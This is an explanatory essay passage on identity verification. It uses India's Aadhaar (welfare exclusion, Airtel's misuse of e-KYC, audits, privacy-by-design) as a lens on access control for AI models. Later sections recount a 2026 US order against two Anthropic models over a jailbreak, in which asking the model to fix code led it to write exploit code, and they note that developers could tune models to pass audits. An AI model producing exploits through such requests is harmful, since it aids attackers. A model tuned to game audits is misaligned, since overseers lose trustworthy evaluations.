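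A second scan helps only if the failures are due to chance. If every genuine customer has an independent 2% chance of being rejected on each scan, only about 40 of them will fail twice, and 96% of the people rejected twice will be impostors. But if the 1,980 genuine customers failed because manual work has worn away their fingerprints, they will fail again, and the second rejection will provide almost no new information.

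Real failures often persist across repeated attempts. In August 2026 India's agriculture ministry made an exception for farmers in Madhya Pradesh whose fingerprints kept failing when they tried to sell pulses at the government's support price. According to IANS's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026), such a farmer must come to the buying centre in person and use up all the permitted attempts. The farmer can then name a representative, who completes the sale after passing their own Aadhaar checks.

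The same arithmetic would apply to an AI operator that answered questions about a model's behaviour. Comparing two hashes produces no false rejects, but a test for dangerous abilities can raise false alarms. If few models are dangerous, most alarms will be false.

### The ration shops of Jharkhand

The best evidence on the harm caused by wrong answers comes from the eastern state of Jharkhand. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the effects of requiring people there to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check to collect subsidised grain. India's public distribution system, which supplies the grain through local dealers, covers about 800 million people.

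The study area had 132 blocks, which are subdivisions of Indian districts. Of these, 87 were chosen at random to get the fingerprint checks first. The other 45 served as a comparison until May 2017, when the checks began there too. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference between the groups in early 2017 was probably due to the checks.

In the comparison blocks, about 20% of the grain went missing before it reached cardholders, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake, so there were few impostors to catch. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an Ideas for India article by the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors, summarises these figures and attributes most of the loss to dealers who handed over less than people were due or recorded sales that never took place. A fingerprint check doesn't stop a dealer from handing over too little, so a woman can authenticate, get her "yes",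 and still leave with five kilograms less than she is owed.

The randomised comparison found that the checks alone did not reduce losses, but that collecting grain cost people more and some went without. Vulnerable groups were affected most. Drèze and co-authors call this "pain without gain", and their own survey of 890 randomly selected households in June 2017 had suggested the same.

In July 2017 the state began to use the records that the checks produced. If a dealer's records showed grain left over, the state deducted that amount from the next delivery. On paper the average dealer in the 87 blocks had more than 7.7 tonnes in stock, about a month's supply, but many had already got rid of theirs. Some told their customers that nothing had arrived. That month 1.6 million more people received no rations, about 13% of beneficiaries. Cardholders bore about half of the cut in deliveries over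 the four months that the policy lasted. The state then suspended the policy for almost a year.

This policy also changed the consequences of a false reject. Drèze and co-authors give the example of a widow whose rough fingerprints don't scan. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, since he wasn't paying for it. Once the state started deducting unrecorded sales from his deliveries, any rice he gave her was at his own expense.

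The two groups of economists disagree about how to describe the overall result. Muralidharan and colleagues report that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze and co-authors object that the fall came only with the July policy, which started everywhere at once and so had no randomised comparison. They see the fall as the state clawing back grain that had already gone missing, with the poor bearing much of the loss. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their reading. Both groups agree that fingerprint checks by themselves caused harm and produced no measurable saving, and the randomised evidence on this is clear enough.

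Both studies date from 2017, and the system has spread since. Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked* reports the central government's figure of 99.7% for ration cards, and reports that 99.8% of ration shops have electronic sales devices. These figures measure coverage, not how often a genuine customer gets a "no". A "no" can also deny people benefits other than grain. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, reported that India would require biometric authentication for refills of subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026.

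### What the signature covers

UIDAI's signature shows who answered, but it doesn't show that the record is correct. UIDAI's specification implies this in its treatment of birth dates. Aadhaar stores a type with each birth date, which can be "verified", "declared" or "approximate". An agency can include a type in its request and find out whether it matches, so a wine shop could ask whether a customer is at least 18 and also whether her birth date is verified. If the shop asks only about her age, it gets the same signed "yes" for a date that somebody estimated at enrolment as for one that UIDAI classes as verified.

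A gap in the records can mislead people even more than an error. In 2017 Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that weren't linked to Aadhaar and counted them among the fake cards it had removed. Its own figures for the cancellations ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Drèze and co-authors point out that, in survey data collected by Muralidharan and colleagues, most of these cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest. The database correctly showed that the cards had no Aadhaar number attached, but officials took this to mean that the cardholders didn't exist.

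An operator's signature on an answer about AI weights would have the same limit. If a developer registers the wrong file as "the model we tested in March", every later comparison with that file can be accurate and signed, yet fail to show whether a model is the one tested in March. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial remedy. They let an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. The verifier could then rely on the proof instead of trusting the operator's comparison, but somebody would still have to check that the right file was registered.

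## Aadhaar in use: misuse by licensed agencies and the audit of the operator

An agency can get a correct answer from an accurate record and then use that answer for something the customer never agreed to. The mobile phone company Bharti Airtel and its sister company, Airtel Payments Bank, did this to millions of people in 2017.

### The Airtel accounts

In March 2017, India's telecom department told phone companies to re-verify their subscribers through Aadhaar. Airtel customers gave shops their Aadhaar numbers and scanned their fingerprints, expecting to keep their phones connected. The shops sent UIDAI e-KYC requests, so Airtel also received the customers' personal details.

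Many of them also acquired an account at Airtel Payments Bank without knowing it. The Hans India (2017) reported a September 2017 notice in which UIDAI alleged that Airtel's retailers were opening these accounts during the check "without informing the purpose of e-KYC". Airtel replied that it opened accounts only with the customer's explicit consent. India's central bank later concluded that Airtel Payments Bank had opened accounts without clear or specific consent, according to the Ministry of Finance's *New Verification Rule for Payment Banks* (2018), a written answer to parliament.

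The new accounts soon began to receive customers' cooking-gas subsidies. The government pays this subsidy directly into people's bank accounts. To find the right bank, it uses the mapper, a table that the National Payments Corporation of India keeps, which lists a bank for each Aadhaar number. When Airtel linked a new account to a customer's Aadhaar number, the entry changed to Airtel Payments Bank, and the subsidy went there from then on. DT Next quotes a statement that this had happened to customers of three oil companies.

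UIDAI sent its first notice on 18 September. Airtel replied that it had separated opening accounts from the phone check, but complaints kept coming, and UIDAI sent a second notice on 24 November. It then examined Airtel's mobile app. According to BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Suspends Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank’s eKYC Licence* (2017), a consent box flashed briefly beside the welcome message, already ticked, with the text "Upgrade or create my Airtel Payment Bank wallet using existing Airtel mobile KYC." UIDAI concluded that the companies had made "false statements" to it. On 15 December it suspended both companies' e-KYC licence keys, and it ordered the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to audit Airtel.

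Press reports differed on how many people the scheme affected. Early reports gave figures of 2.3 million customers and 470 million rupees. A few days later, BloombergQuint's *Airtel Deposits ‘Interim Penalty’ Of Rs 2.5 Crore* (2017) reported 3.1 million customers and 1.9 billion rupees, which Airtel had promised to return. By 21 December, Airtel had repaid 1.38 billion rupees into 5.56 million accounts, according to The Quint's *UIDAI’s Conditional Nod to Airtel for Telecom e-KYC till 10 Jan*. Another 1.38 million people were already spending the subsidy from their Airtel accounts, so Airtel left those accounts in place and had to offer their holders a way to switch back.

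UIDAI charged each company a small penalty of 12.7 million rupees. Together, the two penalties came to about eight rupees per customer, even on the count of 3.1 million customers. The Reserve Bank of India (2018) fined the payments bank a further 50 million rupees in March 2018.

The suspension was more serious, but for the phone company it lasted only six days. Airtel had 282 million subscribers who needed to meet the Supreme Court's 31 March deadline for re-verifying SIM cards, and UIDAI couldn't shut the company out for long without harming them. On 21 December it let Airtel resume, on condition that it use Aadhaar only to issue and re-verify SIM cards, and not to get consent for bank accounts, satellite television or anything else. In March 2018 UIDAI extended this permission and required quarterly compliance reports, according to The Tribune's *UIDAI restores Airtel’s authorisation for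 Aadhaar-based eKYC, with riders*. The payments bank's licence stayed suspended. The central bank had also barred the payments bank from taking new customers from 5 January, but later lifted the ban, as TelecomTalk's *Airtel Payments Bank Receives Necessary Approvals from RBI for Adding New Customers* reports.

An AI operator could end up in the same position as UIDAI. If one cloud company or auditor handled most of the requests to a model, the operator would find it hard to cut that company off, however badly it behaved.

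### What the "yes" was for

The minister responsible for UIDAI told parliament in March 2018 that there had been "no misuse of Aadhaar encryption or impact on UIDAI oversight/monitoring mechanism" (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Siphoning off subsidy funds of subscribers*, 2018).

He was probably right about the encryption. Nobody needed to break it, because Airtel had a valid licence and the customers were genuine. Each fingerprint showed that a customer had taken part in a check, but neither the fingerprint nor UIDAI's signed reply showed what the customer thought the check was for.

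The claim about oversight is harder to accept. UIDAI's log recorded e-KYC requests from a phone company that was expected to make millions of them, so the requests did not look unusual. The case came out because customers noticed that their gas subsidies were missing and complained, and newspapers reported it. The Reserve Bank cites those complaints and reports as its reason for inspecting the payments bank in November 2017.

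If every request had been required to state its purpose, Airtel could truthfully have written "SIM re-verification" each time, because the abuse came afterwards, when the bank relied on a check that the phone company had made. But an inspector could have compared the log with the bank's records and seen millions of new accounts with no matching checks for opening an account. The Reserve Bank closed this route in February 2018 by telling payments banks that they could no longer rely on identity checks by telecom companies.

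UIDAI's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the authority had also penalised Axis Bank for failing in its duties as a requesting agency, according to Scroll.in's *Airtel, Axis Bank fined for breaching terms of Aadhaar authentication*.

### The state auditor's report

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) audits India's government bodies and reports to parliament. The CAG's 2021 report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, covers the five years to March 2019, which include the Airtel affair, and updates some figures to March 2021. Parliament received the report in April 2022.

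The CAG asked UIDAI how many requesting agencies had had the yearly audit that the rules require.

| Year | Requesting agencies | Agencies with an outside audit | Agencies UIDAI audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 223 | 2 | no data |
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 | 8 |
| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 | 8 |

UIDAI pointed to a steady improvement over three years in the share of agencies that had outside audits, from about 35% to 52%. The number of outside audits fell over that period, but the share rose because there were far fewer agencies to audit. The companies that run the private lines into UIDAI's data centres did worse, with nine outside audits among 27 companies in the last of those years.

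The audit arrangements were also rather loose. In April 2018 UIDAI appointed the accounting firm Deloitte to assess all the agencies, but each agency had to approach Deloitte itself. Deloitte gave its report to the agency and sent UIDAI a monthly list of the agencies it had audited, though UIDAI could ask for the reports.

UIDAI also told the CAG that it had "not felt the need so far" to inspect applicants' equipment before licensing them, though it did read an outside audit report before letting an agency go live.

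The Comptroller and Auditor General's (CAG's) findings on fingerprint scanners concern the same period as the Airtel accounts. Older scanners did not encrypt the fingerprint inside the device, so an agency's software could in principle keep a copy and send it again later. UIDAI ordered agencies to switch to registered devices by June 2017, then extended the deadline to April 2018. In the meantime it told them to have their software audited and submit the results by 31 March 2017, but it had received none by that date. Over the next twelve months it handled 3.85 billion e-KYC checks, more than three-quarters of all those since 2013. The CAG complained that UIDAI had no means of knowing whether agencies had stored fingerprints, though the CAG did not report finding any. UIDAI replied that the new devices had removed the risk from April 2018, but this did not address the earlier checks.

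Agencies that store Aadhaar numbers have had to keep them in a separate, secure "vault" since July 2017. UIDAI had not specified the kind or strength of encryption the vaults should use. It relied on the audit reports to check whether agencies had built the vaults properly, but about half of the agencies hadn't produced these reports.

Some of the problems were in the central database itself. By November 2019, UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 Aadhaar numbers as duplicates, and the CAG found different people whose numbers were linked to the same biometric data. UIDAI also couldn't tell how many numbers issued before July 2016 lacked the required supporting documents. Authentication using numbers like these could still return a properly signed "yes".

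The CAG also found that complaints made at UIDAI's regional offices did not get headquarters' attention, although complaints had exposed Airtel. UIDAI also failed to give the CAG some of the files it asked for, including those on information security, details of authentications, customers' complaints and agencies' audit reports. The state's auditor therefore could not fully examine the parts of UIDAI where misuse would be most likely to show.

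In March 2021, UIDAI had 95 people at headquarters and 148 in its regional offices, and many of its posts were vacant. It accepted the CAG's recommendation to audit every agency within three years, although its own rules called for annual audits. The CAG also suggested suspending agencies that missed their audits. That threat would probably work on a small lender, but less well on a company the size of Airtel.

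UIDAI charged agencies nothing for checks until March 2019, and banks and phone companies made 94% of the e-KYC requests in the two and a half years before that. In its audit, the CAG regarded this as lost revenue, while UIDAI replied that fees would have held back good government. UIDAI then charged 20 rupees for an e-KYC check and half a rupee for a yes/no check, with government bodies exempt. An agency that worked out a customer's exact age with seven yes/no questions would have paid 3.50 rupees, so the fee is unlikely to have deterred agencies from doing this.

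### The Supreme Court in 2018

On 26 September 2018, after years of challenges, India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one but limited what UIDAI and private companies could do under it.

The six-month limit on UIDAI's log comes from this judgment, which struck down an earlier rule that let UIDAI archive the records for five years. The shorter limit leaves officials fewer records to look through, but also leaves investigators less time to use them. UIDAI's dealings with Airtel ran from September 2017 to the end of March 2018, more than six months, so under the new limit UIDAI could have deleted the earliest entries before the inquiry ended, unless a dispute or a court order had preserved them.

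The court also struck down the part of section 57 of the Act that had let companies and private individuals seek authentication, along with the rules that made people link their phone numbers and bank accounts to Aadhaar. A month later the Department of Telecom told phone companies to stop using Aadhaar e-KYC (*Discontinuation of Use of 'Aadhaar' e-KYC service*, 2018). But in 2019 Parliament amended the law to allow voluntary use for SIM cards and bank accounts, and the government has since widened private use again.

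Under the original Act, courts could hear a criminal case only if UIDAI brought it. A person whose data an agency had misused could not start a prosecution, even if UIDAI chose to settle with the agency or was itself at fault. The majority said that victims should be able to complain too, and the 2019 amendment allowed this for several offences. An AI operator would have the same conflict of interest if it were the only body able to complain about misuse of its service, especially if the offender was a large customer.

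The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act. Jamaica's Supreme Court drew heavily on this dissent in 2019 when it struck down a similar identity law.

### Insiders and their logs

Airtel was a licensed outsider, but a group of Indian computer scientists has worried more about people inside UIDAI. In *Privacy and Security of Aadhaar* (2017), Agrawal, Banerjee and Sharma called for an independent third party to act as an "online auditor" that checks the system while it is running. They also wrote in The Wire, an Indian news site, that insider attacks, perhaps "at the behest of powerful entities in the state machinery itself", were the biggest threat to privacy and civil liberty.

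They accepted that UIDAI's defences against outside hackers looked adequate, but objected that UIDAI held both the encrypted data and the keys. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it does little against an employee whose job gives access to the keys, or a minister who can give that employee orders. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* points to a further concentration of power, since UIDAI also appoints the bodies that enrol people, the agencies that check them and the companies that carry the requests.

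The logs are useful to an insider even without the fingerprints. Banerjee and Sharma (2019) warn in *Privacy concerns with Aadhaar*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that authentication records may reveal where and when people used Aadhaar and which services they obtained. An official could learn a fair amount about someone's year from a series of entries from a hospital, a bank and a welfare office. Some of this access would be legal, because the Aadhaar Act allows the disclosure of authentication records in the interest of national security, as *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* notes.

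Banerjee and Sharma also object that UIDAI doesn't record what each authentication is for, a policy they call "self-imposed blindness". They cite the Airtel case as an example of a check made for one purpose and used for another.

These two complaints conflict. If the logs are dangerous because they reveal too much about people, adding the purpose makes them more dangerous. The critics respond that the log should record more, but that only programs checked by an outside auditor should be able to read it, with no manual access.

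*Authorisation and access control architecture as a framework for data and privacy* (2018) gives the reason for having the auditor act in advance. It argues that asking for consent, publishing rules and detecting breaches afterwards are unlikely to protect privacy, and that a system should check each access before allowing it. The CAG's figures support this, since the audits meant to follow access often didn't take place.

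### Programs that a regulator approves

Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications*, worked the idea out in detail. (The first author is Prashant Agrawal, whereas Shweta Agrawal wrote the 2017 paper. Banerjee and Sharma worked on both.) Their main example is a database of medical records, where a doctor needs to see a patient's scan. The design works like this:

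1. The hospital writes a program for one task, such as showing the scan to the doctor, with fixed inputs and outputs.
2. An independent regulator examines the program. It decides whether the task is lawful, what risk it poses to privacy, and whether the output contains more than the task needs. People have to do most of this work by hand. The program is also public, so anyone else can look for faults.
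3. The hospital keeps the records on its own computers in encrypted form. The regulator controls the keys but has no physical access to the computers.
4. When the program runs, the hardware sends the regulator a signed statement of exactly which program it is. The regulator compares this with the version it approved.
5. Before reading a record, the program has to ask the regulator. The regulator checks what type of data it wants, who will see the result, and whether that person is entitled to it. In this example, it checks that the patient has in fact consulted the doctor.
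6. If everything is in order, the regulator releases the key to that program alone. The program decrypts the scan and shows it to the doctor, but never outputs the key.

If a hospital employee alters the program to copy scans to a memory stick, the signed statement no longer matches and the regulator withholds the key. A dishonest employee at the regulator has keys but no records to use them on.

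Agrawal and colleagues also apply the design to the subsidy payments misdirected in the Airtel case. A person would have one virtual identity for welfare and another for their bank, with nothing in either to connect them. The person would supply the link between the two in encrypted form, and only an approved program could read it, under the control of a financial regulator. A phone shop that had just checked a SIM card could not redirect someone's gas subsidy, because it would lack both the approved program and the required consent.

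This would have stopped the Airtel abuse more reliably than a field marked "purpose". Agrawal and colleagues point out that existing purpose-based access controls offer weak protection against people who claim the wrong purpose. In their design the purpose is part of the program, so a program that answers "over 18?" can't return an address, even if the agency lies about why it wants a date of birth.

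Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge most of their design's weak points. They assume that the regulator and the organisation holding the data don't collude, but in India both could easily be arms of the same government, and the insiders critics fear most are those acting for the state. Anyone using the design also has to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have found serious leaks in Intel's SGX, which the paper considers first. A doctor can still photograph the screen. The paper is a design study without performance tests, and asking a regulator for permission at every access would put a heavy load on a system the size of Aadhaar. If the regulator's computers failed, ration shops would presumably have to stop too.

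For AI weights, the developer would take the hospital's place. It would hold the encrypted weights, an outside body would hold the keys, and only approved programs could run the model. But an AI model is much harder to approve than a program that displays a scan. A regulator can read such a program line by line to see what it will output, while nobody can tell everything a model might write by reading its weights.

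### The case for not knowing

UIDAI has a better argument for not recording the purpose of a check than the phrase "self-imposed blindness" suggests. Nobody can leak, sell or demand information that UIDAI never collected. The national-security exception gives the government a legal way to get the log, but if the log doesn't include the purpose of a check, no government can get that from UIDAI.

The Supreme Court's majority accepted this reasoning. It noted that UIDAI did not collect the purpose or location of an authentication, and rejected the claim that Aadhaar created a surveillance state. R.S. Sharma, then chairman of India's telecom regulator, similarly wrote that Aadhaar "protects privacy by design" in an opinion feature that also includes the critical piece *Aadhaar is very poorly designed*.

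Agrawal, Banerjee and Sharma, who were critics of Aadhaar, conceded in The Wire that using it to link databases didn't add much to the risk of profiling, because anyone with the databases could already link them by phone number, tax number or ordinary personal details. They thought a single number made linking easier for amateurs, and suggested giving each organisation a different identifier for the same person, which is roughly what UIDAI's tokens now do.

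*Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019) praises the "strong checks and balances" in the design but judges that India dealt inadequately with the fear of state surveillance. The known failures were more ordinary. A phone company misused its access to gain bank customers, and an overstretched authority didn't follow up on audit reports. None of the CAG's main findings describes an official using the log to track someone. Most fears of snooping therefore look overdone, though the evidence is weaker than it should be because the CAG couldn't get the files on security or individual authentications.

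The lack of location data made it harder to track people, but it also made it harder to find out where authentication was failing. UIDAI told the CAG that it had not analysed why authentications failed in different states, because it received no such data. In Jharkhand the failure rate for 2016–17 was 49%, according to a government survey that the CAG cites. In January 2026 UIDAI moved some way towards its critics' position by ordering government agencies to add a code for the benefit scheme to each transaction number.

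### Purpose in an AI operator's log

UIDAI can avoid recording the purpose of an authentication because the request reveals so little. A bank and a ration shop send the same request to check whether a fingerprint matches. The text someone sends to an AI model usually reveals its purpose, so an AI operator that wanted to know as little about purpose as UIDAI does could not keep the text. It could log only who sent a request, when, and how long it was.

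That log would still reveal some misuse. Copying a model by training another on its answers takes many requests, and the number of requests alone might expose the copying. But an approved tester who asks about nerve agents to see whether the model is dangerous would leave the same log entry as one who wants to make them.

Keeping the text would let the operator tell more of these cases apart, but it would also let its staff read what customers ask. It would also show a developer exactly what an auditor had tested, and the developer could then train the model to do well on those questions next time. Not keeping the text therefore helps protect the audit as well as customers' privacy. Aadhaar has no real equivalent of this problem, since UIDAI gains nothing from knowing which customers a bank has checked.

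The Airtel case suggests that an AI operator has a greater need than UIDAI to see what its service is used for. Airtel's customers noticed that their money was missing and knew whom to blame, and it was mostly their complaints that exposed the misuse in 2017. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software harms people who don't know about the request and may never learn that a model was involved, so they can't complain to the operator.

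The regulator's design offers a way to keep the text without letting the developer read it. The log would be encrypted, an outside body would hold the key, and only approved programs could search the log for signs of misuse. For this to work, the outside body must stay independent of the developer, and the programs must be able to recognise misuse in ordinary language, which is much harder than checking whether a patient has consulted a doctor.

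An easier step would be to copy UIDAI's scheme codes and have every licensed user label each request with its purpose. An auditor might have one label for testing and another for everyday office work. The operator would have to rely on the user to label requests truthfully, as UIDAI relies on the agency to report consent truthfully. But if users had to sign their requests, as Aadhaar's agencies do, anyone who applied a false label would leave signed evidence of it.

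## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Customers used these models through a service and never held the weights, so access already worked roughly as it would under an Aadhaar-style system. But Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

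Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems.

### Eighteen days in June

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

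In export law, "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. A French engineer in Boston with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a work visa could not. The wording also seems to bar an American from using the model in Paris, though Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees.

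Anthropic turned off both models that night because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

After talks with officials, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic continued negotiating with the government over which other partners could have it.

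### Why the government acted

Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter. Anthropic learned that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do things its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

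Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found a few software vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. Lutnick publicly said they were lifted because the government had worked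 with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which hardly addresses the technical objection. On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak.

Even if the government was right about the danger, nationality was a poor test for it, because a jailbreak works the same way whoever types it. The order would have allowed access to an American criminal while barring a Canadian nurse who wanted help with a spreadsheet. The eventual remedy didn't depend on nationality. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

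Some observers suspected the order had another motive. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

### Is an answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce fairly often sends such letters to semiconductor exporters about particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign person, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia.

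Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in Ohio shows controlled source code to a Canadian visitor, the law treats the code as exported to Canada. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, and it occurs only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The dispute over Fable 5 is largely about whether a model's answer to a question counts as a release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access probably isn't an export. A user sends and receives text but never sees the weights. Commerce has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), lists three advisory opinions that take this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Commerce still has on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives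 passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the controls already applied.

The government could reply that access leads to copying, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some of a model's outputs are controlled technology because they contain the information needed for a cyberattack. That might cover working attack code, but it would be a strange reason to block every other answer.

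Both analyses find that export law applies more easily to a model's weights than to its answers. The law thus roughly distinguishes between holding a copy of a model and using it through a service. An order limited to the weights would have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

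### A question about every user

To obey the order without shutting down, Anthropic needed to know whether each user was a foreign person. A yes/no service seems ideal for answering that question. Anthropic would have been the verifier, as a bank is with Aadhaar. The record would have been the user's citizenship or residence status, and the operator some body that already held it.

The United States has no such operator for companies to ask. Its nearest equivalent is E-Verify, a government service that employers use to check whether a new recruit may work in the country. But a foreigner with a work visa gets a "yes" from E-Verify and is still a foreign person under export law. Another government service, SAVE, checks citizenship and immigration status, but it serves public agencies. Neither was built to confirm to a company that a chatbot user living in Lagos is American.

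Aadhaar couldn't have shown whether a user was a foreign national either. Section 9 of the Aadhaar Act provides that neither an Aadhaar number nor its authentication is, by itself, proof of citizenship. Enrolment is based on residence, so a foreigner who has lived in India for 182 of the past 365 days can get a number. If India ordered a company to keep foreigners away from a model, the company could use Aadhaar to confirm that a user was the person enrolled under a number, but not that the person was Indian.

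Ordinary identity documents are not much better. A driver's licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen. A French passport shows that its holder is French, but not whether she has a green card. To determine each person's status correctly, Anthropic would have needed different documents from different people, and staff who could interpret them.

It would also have needed them for a very large number of people. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions. If 200 million people had gone through a check and 1% of the genuine Americans and residents among, say, 50 million eligible users had failed it, half a million people would have had a justified complaint. (The figures of 50 million and 1% are invented.)

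Business customers make the problem harder. When a company builds Claude into its software, requests reach Anthropic under the company's account, and Anthropic may not know who typed them. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Anthropic would have had to rely on such a customer to sort its staff by nationality.

Letting in even one foreign person could break the law and expose Anthropic to penalties, which would be far worse for the company than losing an American customer. Anthropic had no way to tell the two apart that Friday evening, so the legally safe course was to refuse everyone. India's ration dealers faced a milder version of this choice when the state began to charge them for grain they gave out without a successful fingerprint check.

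A service that confirmed citizenship would have spared Anthropic's American users the shutdown, but if the government answered each query itself, its log would list everyone who had tried to use Fable 5. A signed credential on the user's phone, like the one in India's Aadhaar app, could avoid this by proving citizenship alone, without a query to the government. Most people would need to have the credential before the order came.

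### Passports, selfies and hardware keys

Anthropic had a way to check identities in June 2026 but was introducing it for only a few uses. *Identity verification on Claude* says that the user photographs a physical government-issued identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects the images and makes the check, which typically takes less than five minutes.

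Persona, not Anthropic, stores the document and the selfie. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images, but its staff can open a person's records on Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. The arrangement falls somewhere between Aadhaar's yes/no check and e-KYC, because Anthropic can look at the record without keeping a copy.

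The contract lets Persona use the data only to run the checks and improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic says it won't train its models on the data and will share it with others only where the law requires. Users have to take most of this on trust. They can appeal if Anthropic bans them, but the help page doesn't offer a history like Aadhaar's, which shows holders who has checked them, or mention an outside audit of who opens the records.

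Persona's checks also require more disclosure than the newest forms of Aadhaar. Anthropic refuses digital and mobile identity documents, the only kind that could let someone share one field and hide the rest, so users have to show the whole card. The practical reason is that a physical card and a live face are harder to fake from a distance than a screenshot, but a properly signed digital document would be even harder to fake.

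OpenAI has a separate programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved users more freedom for tasks such as searching software for flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI added hardware keys to the programme, which are small devices that a person plugs into a computer or taps on a phone to log in. Each key contains a secret number that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the server sends a new challenge, the key signs it with the secret number, and the server checks the signature against a public key that it stored when the user registered the device.

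Nobody has to show an identity document at login. OpenAI checks that the person has the registered key, and needs to store only the public key to do so. This protects well against stolen passwords and makes it harder to sell an approved account to strangers over the internet, but it doesn't stop an approved user from handing the key to someone nearby.

The key also can't establish who the user is. Somebody must do that first, by examining a document or trusting an employer's word. An outside expert can test whether the login method is secure, because the standards for such keys are public, but would need OpenAI's admission records to find out whether it approved the right people.

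### The trusted-partner list

When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, he dropped the nationality restriction for everyone the annex covered. Engineers, foreign or American, could use the model only if their employer was on the list. This was far easier to administer, because Anthropic had to recognise only a limited number of organisations by their accounts and could leave each one to identify its own staff.

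The same day, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to about 20 government-approved partners, which it didn't name. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Axios reported that the administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as making government approval a formal practice.

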